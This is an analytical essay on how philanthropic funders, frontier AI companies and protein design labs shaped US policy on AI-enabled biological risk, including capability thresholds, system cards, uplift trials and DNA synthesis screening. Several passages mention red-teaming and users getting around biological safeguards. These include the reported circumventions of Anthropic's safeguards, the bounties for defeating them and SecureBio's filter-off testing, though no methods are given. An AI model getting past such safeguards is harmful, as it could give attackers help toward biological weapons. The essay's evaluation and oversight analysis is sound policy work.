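Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest, especially if the funder's backers might gain. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that it was misguided to think financial interests motivated the funder or its grantees.

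Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs or direct fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without a formal test of beliefs, the programme could attract like-minded people, since those most worried about catastrophic risks would be most likely to apply.

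The evidence that these fellows influenced biosecurity policy is thin. Young's office said that its biosecurity fellow had limited involvement in AI policy and mainly supported Young's work as a member of a national commission on biotechnology. That work may have been closer to biosecurity policy than AI work would have been, but Politico did not trace any biosecurity clause to the fellow. A Senate Commerce Committee fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Other offices said that senators or senior staff made the decisions, but they would be likely to say this whether or not it was true.

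Supporters and critics of the network agree that it grew because Washington had too few people who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. Other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows. The shortage is a good reason to accept outside help, but it also makes each fellow more influential, because an office with nobody else who knows the subject can do little to check the advice.

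The government can also borrow specialists under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A university or think tank lends an employee to an agency and usually keeps paying the salary, which the government may reimburse. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several federal agencies about the use of this law to recruit AI staff. According to the Examiner, he argued there was reason to fear that these recruits were shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He also accused large AI companies of using the arrangement to influence the Biden administration from inside.

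In April 2026 the Washington Examiner described one such appointment, based on documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used this kind of appointment to hire Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

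Through the reimbursement, taxpayers ultimately paid for Buchanan's work in government, even though Open Philanthropy had provided almost all the money for the centre he came from. Horizon, by contrast, covered its fellows' salaries with philanthropic money. Despite this difference, critics often treat secondments and Horizon fellowships as the same thing. The connection between Matheny and Buchanan is still good evidence of a network, because a former director of a philanthropically funded centre brought in a colleague, and both were then in a position to advise the president's staff.

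Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

None of this shows control of biological policy. The Examiner's main example of Buchanan's work is the restriction of advanced chip exports to China. As evidence that the policy suited Anthropic, the Examiner cites a letter in which the company urged the new Trump administration to keep the restrictions. The restrictions already existed, so the letter is evidence that Anthropic agreed with them, but not that the company caused them. The Examiner doesn't link Buchanan or Matheny to any particular biological provision.

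### Papers and meetings

Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, made a better documented attempt to change policy. In April 2023, the month RAND received a $5.5 million gift for technology policy, he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished.

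In September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI, particularly biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is stronger evidence of influence than a list of grants, because a politician credited the witnesses with affecting how he saw the problem. But Congress did not adopt licensing, the most restrictive policy that people in the network openly advocated, despite their excellent access. RAND influenced an official text more directly by helping to draft Executive Order 14110.

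The network also had papers on synthesis screening. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* made five recommendations to the federal government, aimed at reducing risk while protecting the American biotechnology industry. The paper's history of screening begins in 2006, when journalists from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address. A proposal like this can be useful to officials even if little in it is new, because someone has to turn a general idea into instructions for an agency.

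Meetings may have had more effect than papers because they produced things that suppliers could use. NTI and the World Economic Forum brought together specialists from industry, universities, government and civil society to develop a common screening tool. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, is now responsible for that work. In 2024, NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a vaccine funder, launched a compact that commits research funders to consider biosecurity when they give grants. Sentinel Bio was a founding signatory.

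In 2024, philanthropic money also helped start the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, toolmakers, officials and scientists. Its members have sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and want regulators to adopt the result as a standard. If a government did so, it would be a strong example of philanthropic influence, but it would be hard to credit the funder alone because industry experts do much of the work and now pay part of the cost.

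### Why Sentinel Bio backed synthesis screening

Sentinel Bio began in 2024 and both conducts research and gives grants. Its staff say that they spent several months comparing more than 200 points at which someone could make biological misuse harder, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. A biosecurity consultancy and three research contractors helped, and the work built on an earlier RAND report. They found nothing more promising than synthetic DNA, for three reasons:

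1. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it, whereas most other supplies matter only for a narrow class of threats.
2. An order shows what the customer wants as well as who the customer is. An order for ordinary laboratory equipment reveals little about its purpose.
3. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the US, China or the EU, so a few governments could cover most of the market.

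These are good reasons for choosing DNA over pipettes, but they don't show whether governments should prefer screening to restrictions on biological AI models. The Institute for Progress essay lists these models among the other points that need controls. The staff also found access to live pathogens comparably important. The essay gives no date for the comparison, and Sentinel was already funding screening work in 2024, so the comparison could have led to the choice or confirmed it afterwards.

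To estimate how much screening would be enough, Sentinel worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a simple probability model. In the model, a malicious buyer may be deterred, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or be caught, and can sometimes try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, but the benefits grew quickly above 50–60%. Sentinel therefore set a target of more than 80% by 2030, which its staff describe as ambitious but not based on any special threshold. They also want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, legitimate customers to have cheap and easy access, and malicious buyers to be unable to tell which suppliers screen.

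The staff concluded that voluntary screening would never reach the necessary coverage and that governments should make it compulsory. Philanthropy can make a mandate easier to achieve. The essay argues that advocates have a stronger case if they can point to free tools that keep suppliers' costs down. A funder could plausibly have influence this way without contacting an official, since the tools make a mandate look less expensive before anyone proposes it.

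NSTM-6 gave Sentinel some of what it wanted. Monrad and colleagues called it a big step towards their goals, though it covers only buyers with federal research money. It may also conflict with one of their aims. The June essay warned against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, but a system of certified suppliers is hard to run unless buyers can find out who is certified. Tessa Alexanian, who had spent the previous few years building an open-source screening tool, joined Sentinel to lead its DNA work on the day the White House issued the policy. Her new colleagues describe her as a key adviser on numerous major policy efforts. They also say they would give screening a lower priority if technical advances made it less robust.

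Sentinel Bio's funders are harder to identify. In a copy of its home page, Sentinel says that it pools money from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, and that they have no influence over its research or grants. Its tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, reports $10.58 million in contributions between May and December 2024 but omits the donors' names. At least $8.8 million came from donors who each gave more than 2% of the total. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether Sentinel is independent of Open Philanthropy's donors or partly another channel for their money.

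The return shows that Sentinel gave $330,000 to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium for work on screening systems, and $150,000 to Panorama Global to support advocacy on policy for synthetic DNA and RNA. Sentinel also credits its grants with leading to public commitments on the safe use of AI in protein design. This is the funder's own account of its success, and the scientists who signed such commitments may have had their own reasons for doing so.

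Some of the people involved advise several funders. Joshua Monrad, a co-founder of Sentinel, is also a biosecurity adviser to the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad*. When he worked at Effective Giving, another donor organisation, he and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy reviewed a guide to biosecurity giving for Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records that Sentinel advised an outside donor to give the Johns Hopkins center $1,076,000 in November 2024. These ties support the idea of a network, and they mean that counting each funder separately overstates how many separate judgements were behind the money.

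### Does the network exaggerate the danger?

Critics have long accused the network of drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on speculative harms was almost a caricature of reality. She was concerned about bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the emphasis on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would seriously consider AI only once and would focus on the wrong problem. RAND answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time.

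Raji also thought that licensing would help established companies, because few others could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. The companies disagreed with each other. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". It is therefore hard to conclude that the network wanted licensing on behalf of the AI companies connected to it.

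These criticisms were mainly about AI catastrophes in general, so the claims about biology need to be judged on separate evidence. Sentinel helped pay for the laboratory trial in which language models gave novices no significant overall help. A network interested only in alarming people would have had little reason to fund a test that could produce such a result. But Sentinel's staff also stress that participants with AI did better on 16 of 17 tasks, and they would bet that this will be the last null finding of its kind. Either side can cite the trial, depending on how quickly they expect models to improve.

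Sentinel's economic argument has a similar weakness. In an essay, its staff cite an estimate from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Open Philanthropy has funded the Centre and RAND Europe's parent organisation, so the estimate is not independent of the network, though it may still be right. Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics, and the essay acknowledges that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon. Someone who thought such an attack much less likely would calculate a much smaller benefit.

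## The case that frontier AI companies set the terms

The likelihood of a biological attack depends partly on what AI models can do, and frontier AI companies hold much of the evidence about that. They also warned politicians early about biological risks, wrote their own definitions of a dangerous model, and largely decide which test results the public sees. Even if a government rejected everything they asked for, it could still think about the risk in their terms.

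### The July 2023 hearing

Anthropic's chief executive gave an influential early version of the argument to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, asked senators to concentrate on risks he expected within two to three years, above all the misuse of biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, whom he did not name, studying whether AI could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, the ones people can't learn from Google or textbooks. He reported that AI could supply some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk future systems would supply all of them unless someone added safeguards.

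Amodei described the findings only in outline, which was sensible given the subject, so senators could not check them from the testimony. He offered private briefings and said Anthropic had already briefed a number of US officials and private research institutes, all of whom found the results disquieting. This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, since he was the one reporting how other people reacted.

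TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reports that senators from both parties expressed alarm, mostly about a biological attack. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the other witnesses as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, so the senators heard about biological weapons from three AI experts and no biosecurity specialist.

Amodei himself pointed out, however, that Jason Matheny of RAND had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March. The idea therefore did not originate with the companies, and Matheny's earlier warning fits the philanthropic explanation at least as well as the company one. Anthropic contributed test results on its own models, which made the warning harder to dismiss as speculation.

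Amodei's proposed remedies were all about AI. He wanted the US to protect advanced chips and trained models from theft, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and fund research on testing. Four days earlier, the White House had announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, had volunteered to do this kind of testing. Amodei wanted Congress to make such testing compulsory, and accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. He made no recommendation about DNA suppliers, although HHS had issued its first screening guidance for them in 2010.

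Three years later, Anthropic (2026) did ask for compulsory screening, in a policy proposal called the *Advanced AI Framework*. The requirement would cover gene synthesis companies and manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers. Anthropic acknowledged that biological resilience was an old policy area with its own experts and said it wanted to build on their work. On this evidence, the company helped persuade politicians that AI made biology more dangerous, but took one of its main remedies from people who had been promoting it for years.

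The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give novices significant help with known weapons. OpenAI had put its ChatGPT agent in a similar category in July 2025, but only as a precaution, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The forecast looks roughly right by the companies' own measurements. But a precautionary label doesn't establish that a model has the capability, and the laboratory trial with novices found no significant overall help.

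### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic (2023) put its first Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in September 2023. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December and said it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Policies like these set the capabilities at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with first proposing such policies.

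The two companies' current biological thresholds are similar. The wording for Anthropic follows MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's models.

| Company | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: lets a well-resourced team replace the very specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon |
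| OpenAI | Tier 2: gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help |

The columns match Sandbrink's distinction between lowering the barrier to misuse and raising the ceiling of harm, though the companies now test their general-purpose models for both. The companies may have taken the distinction from biosecurity specialists, or reached it on their own because it is a natural way to divide the subject.

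Small choices in these definitions can change how much risk a company reports. OpenAI compares a model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. It therefore can't excuse a new model by arguing that a competitor's chatbot already gives the same help. A company that compared its model with the latest competing chatbot could report almost no added risk at every release, even if the total risk kept rising.

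Companies can also change the rules. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that one developer cannot control the overall risk by itself. This is a reasonable argument about competition, but Anthropic needed no government's permission to make the change, which shows how little a voluntary threshold can guarantee.

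### How a biological test reaches government

Anthropic's releases from May to September 2026 are a good example, because the company was testing models close to its threshold for novel weapons. On 26 May it revised that threshold, saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later it published the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.8. According to MCNAIR, this card introduced a new automated test for the CB-2 threshold.

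Mythos 5 followed in June. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. The July decision relied in part on the June judgement about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called less clear.

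Anthropic revised the threshold shortly before releasing a model that came close to it, which is awkward. The revision may well have been an improvement, and the dates alone don't show that it changed the result. But to check, an outsider would need the old and new definitions and the full test results, which the company controls.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, released on 1 September, describes two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biological tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with a different level of safeguards. Congress has not given any agency broad authority to regulate AI models, so Anthropic largely decides who gets which version.

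Companies often hire outsiders to help run their tests. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, describes an uplift study for which Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside graders make it harder for a company to favour its own model, but Anthropic still designed the study. The groups were also small enough that a few unusually good or bad participants could change the result. The Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

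The company then decides how much to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several system cards and similar reports against STREAM, a list of what readers need to know about a biological or chemical test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. Companies sometimes reported the same test differently, which makes their models harder to compare.

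These counts measure how well a company documents a test, so a poor score doesn't mean that the test was bad. Some omissions are justified, because publishing a full set of questions and answers about dangerous pathogens could be dangerous. But whatever the reason for an omission, outsiders have to take more of the company's conclusion on trust.

Policy analysts rely on companies' published results. In its report for policymakers, CSIS based much of its argument about chatbots on OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards and on Amodei's 2023 forecast. It singled out one Anthropic employee who scored 91% in a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above the company's 80% threshold for a substantial increase in risk. CSIS also reported that the average score was below the threshold, but the employee's score is easier to remember. CSIS also had some independent evidence, notably a study in which o3 outperformed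 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

Company documents also reach Congress through the Congressional Research Service. In November 2026 it summarised OpenAI's May framework and Anthropic's June proposal for legislators. It also described a September report in which Anthropic said that some users had got around its biological safeguards. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. Without the company's report, Congress might never have heard about these cases. Relying on company reports in this way can give a company influence over what legislators worry about, even if nobody from the company speaks to them.

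### How independent are the outside testers?

SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows unusually clearly what access outsiders get. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Three specialists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model. SecureBio also ran its own tests. On one, a set of 322 questions about practical virology, the later version scored 52%, a higher score than any human expert had achieved on it.

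With the filters off, the model still refused many requests, including most of the tasks that involved operating biological AI models, so SecureBio could draw few conclusions about how well it would have done them. Some refusals still contained useful information. A week was long enough for the testers to compare the model with its rivals, but not to determine whether a highly motivated user could defeat the safeguards, which is the most important question for security. They did not systematically try to defeat the safeguards themselves, and said they were unsure whether such a user could.

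SecureBio showed independence by writing its own questions and publishing conclusions that OpenAI may not have liked. But it depended on OpenAI for access to an unreleased model, and its grant from the OpenAI Foundation is another tie.

Government testers also work with the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The biological evaluations in Anthropic's November 2025 and February 2026 system cards include red teaming with CAISI, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Each card devotes less than a page to this red teaming. The November card also has a section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, but it is in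 a different chapter from the biological results, so the section is not evidence that the institute checked those results.

Because the public summaries are brief, outsiders can't tell how often CAISI disagreed with a company or whether any disagreement changed a release. They would need this information to measure the government's independence. The government may have learned more than the summaries show, since CAISI can discuss sensitive findings privately.

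OpenAI and Anthropic differ on outside review. In May, OpenAI wrote only that it "may" seek input from external experts. Anthropic's June proposal would require large developers to use at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review. Anthropic also wants safeguards, such as government ratings or random assignment, to keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Under such a system, an organisation like SecureBio might have to disclose its funders to qualify.

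In September 2026, ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls and an external auditor. For biology, embedded evaluators could be more useful than an auditor, because they could watch staff run a test and ask about results that never reach the system card. An auditor might only confirm that a company had followed its own threshold, even if the company had chosen it badly.

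### What the companies asked for and what they got

The best evidence that companies influenced regulation is how closely some laws resemble their voluntary policies. Anthropic says it advocated for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's code of practice, all of which require transparency similar to its own. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of agenda-setting, which suggests that the companies helped decide what regulation looks like.

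The laws have in turn changed the companies' documents. OpenAI wrote its May framework to meet its obligations under the California law and the EU code, so it is more a compliance document than a policy proposal. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* distinguishes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy from a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers biological threats among others. A similarity between a company's policy and a law is therefore evidence of the company's influence only if the company's version came first.

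At the federal level, the companies have had much less success with their public requests. Amodei's 2023 proposal for tests that models must pass before release is still not law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The US instead adopted NSTM-6, which gives AI developers no comparable duties.

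Whether this counts as a defeat depends on whether the companies meant what they said. If they did, they got the screening they support but not the duties on developers they also support. A cynic would answer that companies risk little by asking for strict laws that Congress is unlikely to pass. Public statements can't settle this, but company emails or lobbyists' notes could.

Some people also suspect that large companies want regulation because it hurts smaller ones. CSIS attributes a version of this view to Vice President J.D. Vance, but thinks that calls for more security are justified for biological weapons. It notes that even Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a longstanding opponent of AI regulation, has acknowledged the risk. Anthropic's proposal is also less open to this charge because it would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year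 from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below those limits would have no new duties, although it might have trouble meeting them if it grew.

### Two replies

Defenders of the companies can point to findings the companies disclosed against their own commercial interest. Anthropic had little to gain by telling customers and regulators that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers, or that it was less sure than before about novel weapons. Blocking biological tasks in the general version may also cost it sales to legitimate scientists. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. NTI, a biosecurity organisation that does not build models, called OpenAI's approach to biosecurity commendable in *Risky Business*, but thought the real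 test would be how the protections performed.

The published warnings are good evidence that these companies don't simply hide bad news. Warnings can also serve as advertising, since a model that worries biosecurity specialists seems impressive, but that motive explains dramatic claims about capability better than admissions of uncertainty. The warnings don't show what else the companies found, or whether chatbots deserved so much of politicians' attention.

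The other reply is that governments can't test alone. They would need access to unreleased models, people who understand both virology and AI, and secure places to do the work. The US has some of this expertise at NIST and CAISI, but CSIS warned in 2025 that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened it. The companies say they want governments to have more capacity. Anthropic thinks a government agency should ideally be able to do the independent evaluator's job, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) asks governments to create secure environments for evaluation.

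This is a good defence of the companies' motives, but it also supports the claim that they have influence. Officials who can't check a result have to rely on the company that produced it, even if that company is honest and would prefer more scrutiny.

OpenAI is also becoming a supplier of biodefence tools. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers selected developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. According to the Miami Herald, the first participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI briefed the White House and several federal agencies before the launch. Officials may listen more carefully to a company whose tools they use, though the relationship also gives the government some power over OpenAI. The company excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from approved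 uses, using the definition in President Trump's May 2025 order.

### Compared with the developers of biological AI models

Frontier companies have far more capacity to lobby than most developers of biological AI models, but the difference is hard to quantify. By one count, industry hired 85% of Washington's AI lobbyists in 2023, but that count doesn't separate frontier companies from biological model developers. US lobbying reports list the subjects each client lobbied on but give only total spending, so a company's spending on biosecurity can't be separated from its spending on chips, copyright or anything else.

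Other signs of access are easier to compare. One of the three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing came from Anthropic, and none came from a protein design lab. The seven companies that made voluntary commitments that month were all large technology companies or developers of general-purpose models. Amodei and OpenAI have both described private briefings for officials. Between May and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published at least four substantial documents on AI safety policy or biodefence. The 2026 open letter on screening had many more signatories from AI companies than heads of academic protein design labs.

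The frontier AI companies and the protein designers overlap. Google DeepMind makes both Gemini and AlphaFold, and OpenAI now has a model built for biology, so both companies can speak to officials as developers of biological AI as well as chatbots. A university lab or a non-profit such as the Arc Institute has no comparable policy operation, and its researchers usually have to take time away from science to make their case.

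Yet the developers who had less say in the policy also have lighter obligations. Forkast, a news site, reported that a White House framework completed in August 2026 leaves open-weight models out of federal security review, which would exempt Evo 2. The size limits in Anthropic's proposal would also exempt almost any university or non-profit. Lawmakers may have spared these developers because their models seemed less dangerous or harder to control, or because the people who brought the problem to Congress mostly talked about chatbots. CSIS wanted CAISI to test the most capable biological AI models too, including non-commercial ones. Without such tests, policymakers will continue to have much more evidence about the models whose developers publish system cards.

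## Protein design labs and biological-model developers as policy voices

Developers of biological AI models now have almost no federal duties in the US. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold specifically for models trained mainly on biological data, but President Trump revoked the order. One explanation is that developers headed off regulation by promising to govern themselves and by pointing officials towards DNA suppliers. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, said their best-known pledge might "forestall onerous regulations" but was short on concrete actions. Another explanation is that developers had little influence, and officials left their models alone because they were focused on chatbots or because screening DNA orders was easier.

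### The 2024 commitments

The pledge grew out of a summit that David Baker's Institute for Protein Design held in Seattle on 25 October 2023. The guests included computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and representatives of the White House science office, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. The White House presence is good evidence that the institute had access to policymakers, but the summit came too late to have had much effect on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed five days later. After the summit, the institute announced in *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023) that it would help write voluntary guidelines for researchers.

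The guidelines came out on 8 March 2024 as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (Carter, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), also known as Responsible AI x Biodesign. Signatories make ten voluntary commitments. The third is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that demonstrate industry-standard screening. Suggested ways to do this include sharing a list of such suppliers, making screening a condition of publication and supporting policies that require screening. The fourth is to help improve screening.

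They also promise to keep evaluating their models, to try to fix any meaningful risks before release, and to limit the release of models whose risks they can't fix. They commit to holding regular secure meetings and reporting worrying research practices as well.

The promise about DNA is much easier to check than the promises about models. A laboratory's purchase records would show whether it had bought from a supplier that screens, whereas a developer has to judge for itself which risks are "meaningful". Nobody audits either promise, and each signatory decides how to carry them out. The DNA promise was also easy to keep, since most major suppliers already belonged to the IGSC and followed its screening protocol. Seven weeks later, the White House published its 2024 framework, which attached a similar condition to federal research money, so American signatories with federal grants would have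 had to comply anyway.

UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported that more than 100 senior scientists had signed a commitment to responsible AI development. The number reached 154 within a week, according to *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) from Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein modelling software together. By April 2025 there were 186 signatories. Most worked at universities or research institutes, and roughly a quarter worked for companies, including Ginkgo Bioworks, Profluent and Generate Biomedicines.

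GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that the first signatories included a co-chair and another member of the president's council of science advisers, but no Google DeepMind researchers. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025, but the list did not include Demis Hassabis or his fellow Nobel laureate John Jumper.

Only two of the ten drafters also signed as scientists: Jeffrey Gray of Johns Hopkins University and Alexander Rives, a co-founder of EvolutionaryScale. The others included Lynda Stuart, then executive director of the Institute for Protein Design, and Claudia Emerson, who works on ethics and policy at McMaster University. Another drafter, Claire Qureshi, is listed among the supporters as a member of Sentinel Bio, which makes Sentinel's claim to have helped bring about such commitments more credible. Andrew Hebbeler is listed there under the Coalition for Epidemic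 Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the vaccine funder.

Sarah Carter, listed under Science Policy Consulting in NTI's *AI x Bio Statement* (2025), also helped draft the commitments. In 2015, she and Robert Friedman argued for tying federal money to suppliers that screen. The designers' promise about DNA may therefore have come from a biosecurity policy specialist. Only drafts or emails could show whether Carter proposed it or the designers had already reached the same view.

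The pledge's supporters, a separate group from its signatories, included Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, James Diggans of the IGSC and Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience. Another supporter, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was blunter than the pledge. In a post quoted by DailyAI, he urged governments to "regulate and control the protein synthesis machines and firmware, not the AI research itself". He said he had promoted the same idea at the UK's AI Safety Summit.

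### A plan to record all DNA synthesis

Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church made a similar argument in *Science* six weeks before the commitments came out. They warned in *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024) that overly restrictive AI regulation could hold back protein design. They proposed that synthesis machines check every new genetic sequence and that suppliers keep a record of everything they make. Encryption would protect trade secrets, and investigators could search the records only in an emergency, under criteria agreed in advance. The rules would be international and also cover benchtop synthesisers.

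Baker and Church wanted records of DNA orders because screening may miss AI-designed proteins that resemble nothing in nature. With complete records, investigators could trace a new threat to the people who had ordered its DNA. They also thought knowing about the records might deter attackers.

This would be a demanding policy, though it would mainly affect companies that make DNA and synthesis machines. A protein design laboratory would lose some privacy over its orders but could keep publishing its software. Church had published a proposal for controlling DNA synthesis in 2004, when nobody was proposing to regulate protein design models, so he did not adopt the idea just to protect AI by shifting the burden to another industry.

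The weaker part of the argument is the claim that tracing would work because nobody is likely to make a dangerous agent on the first attempt. This assumes that somebody would notice the failed attempts. If an attacker failed in private, there would be nothing to investigate until an attempt succeeded, and by then the records would mainly help to identify the culprit. They would still help investigators stop a second attack, and deterrence would not depend on anyone noticing a failure.

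The 2024 framework required suppliers to keep records of orders, but the IGSC already recommended logging, so Baker and Church can't be credited with the basic idea. Their case for records, including the point about deterrence, also appears in the *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* of June 2026, which Baker signed. This could reflect their influence, but police and customs officers have long used the same reasoning about records of many other things.

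The designers continued to emphasise screening. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a January 2025 meeting of scientists and policymakers, with CEPI and Sentinel Bio among the partners. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published that June, gives advice from the workshop that followed. Its first recommended action was screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences. Five of its 12 authors had helped to draft the 2024 commitments.

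### What developers did to their own models

Some developers also took precautions themselves by restricting their models. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2. For the open version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and material from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Both models came out after the pledge, which leading developers of both had signed.

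It is less clear how much protection leaving out training data gives. A model trained without certain data will usually be worse at related tasks, but further training has already partly undone Evo 2's omission. Even if beginners can't reverse an omission, skilled teams might, and they are the main worry with biological AI models. The developer can't recall the model if someone later finds a better way around the omission.

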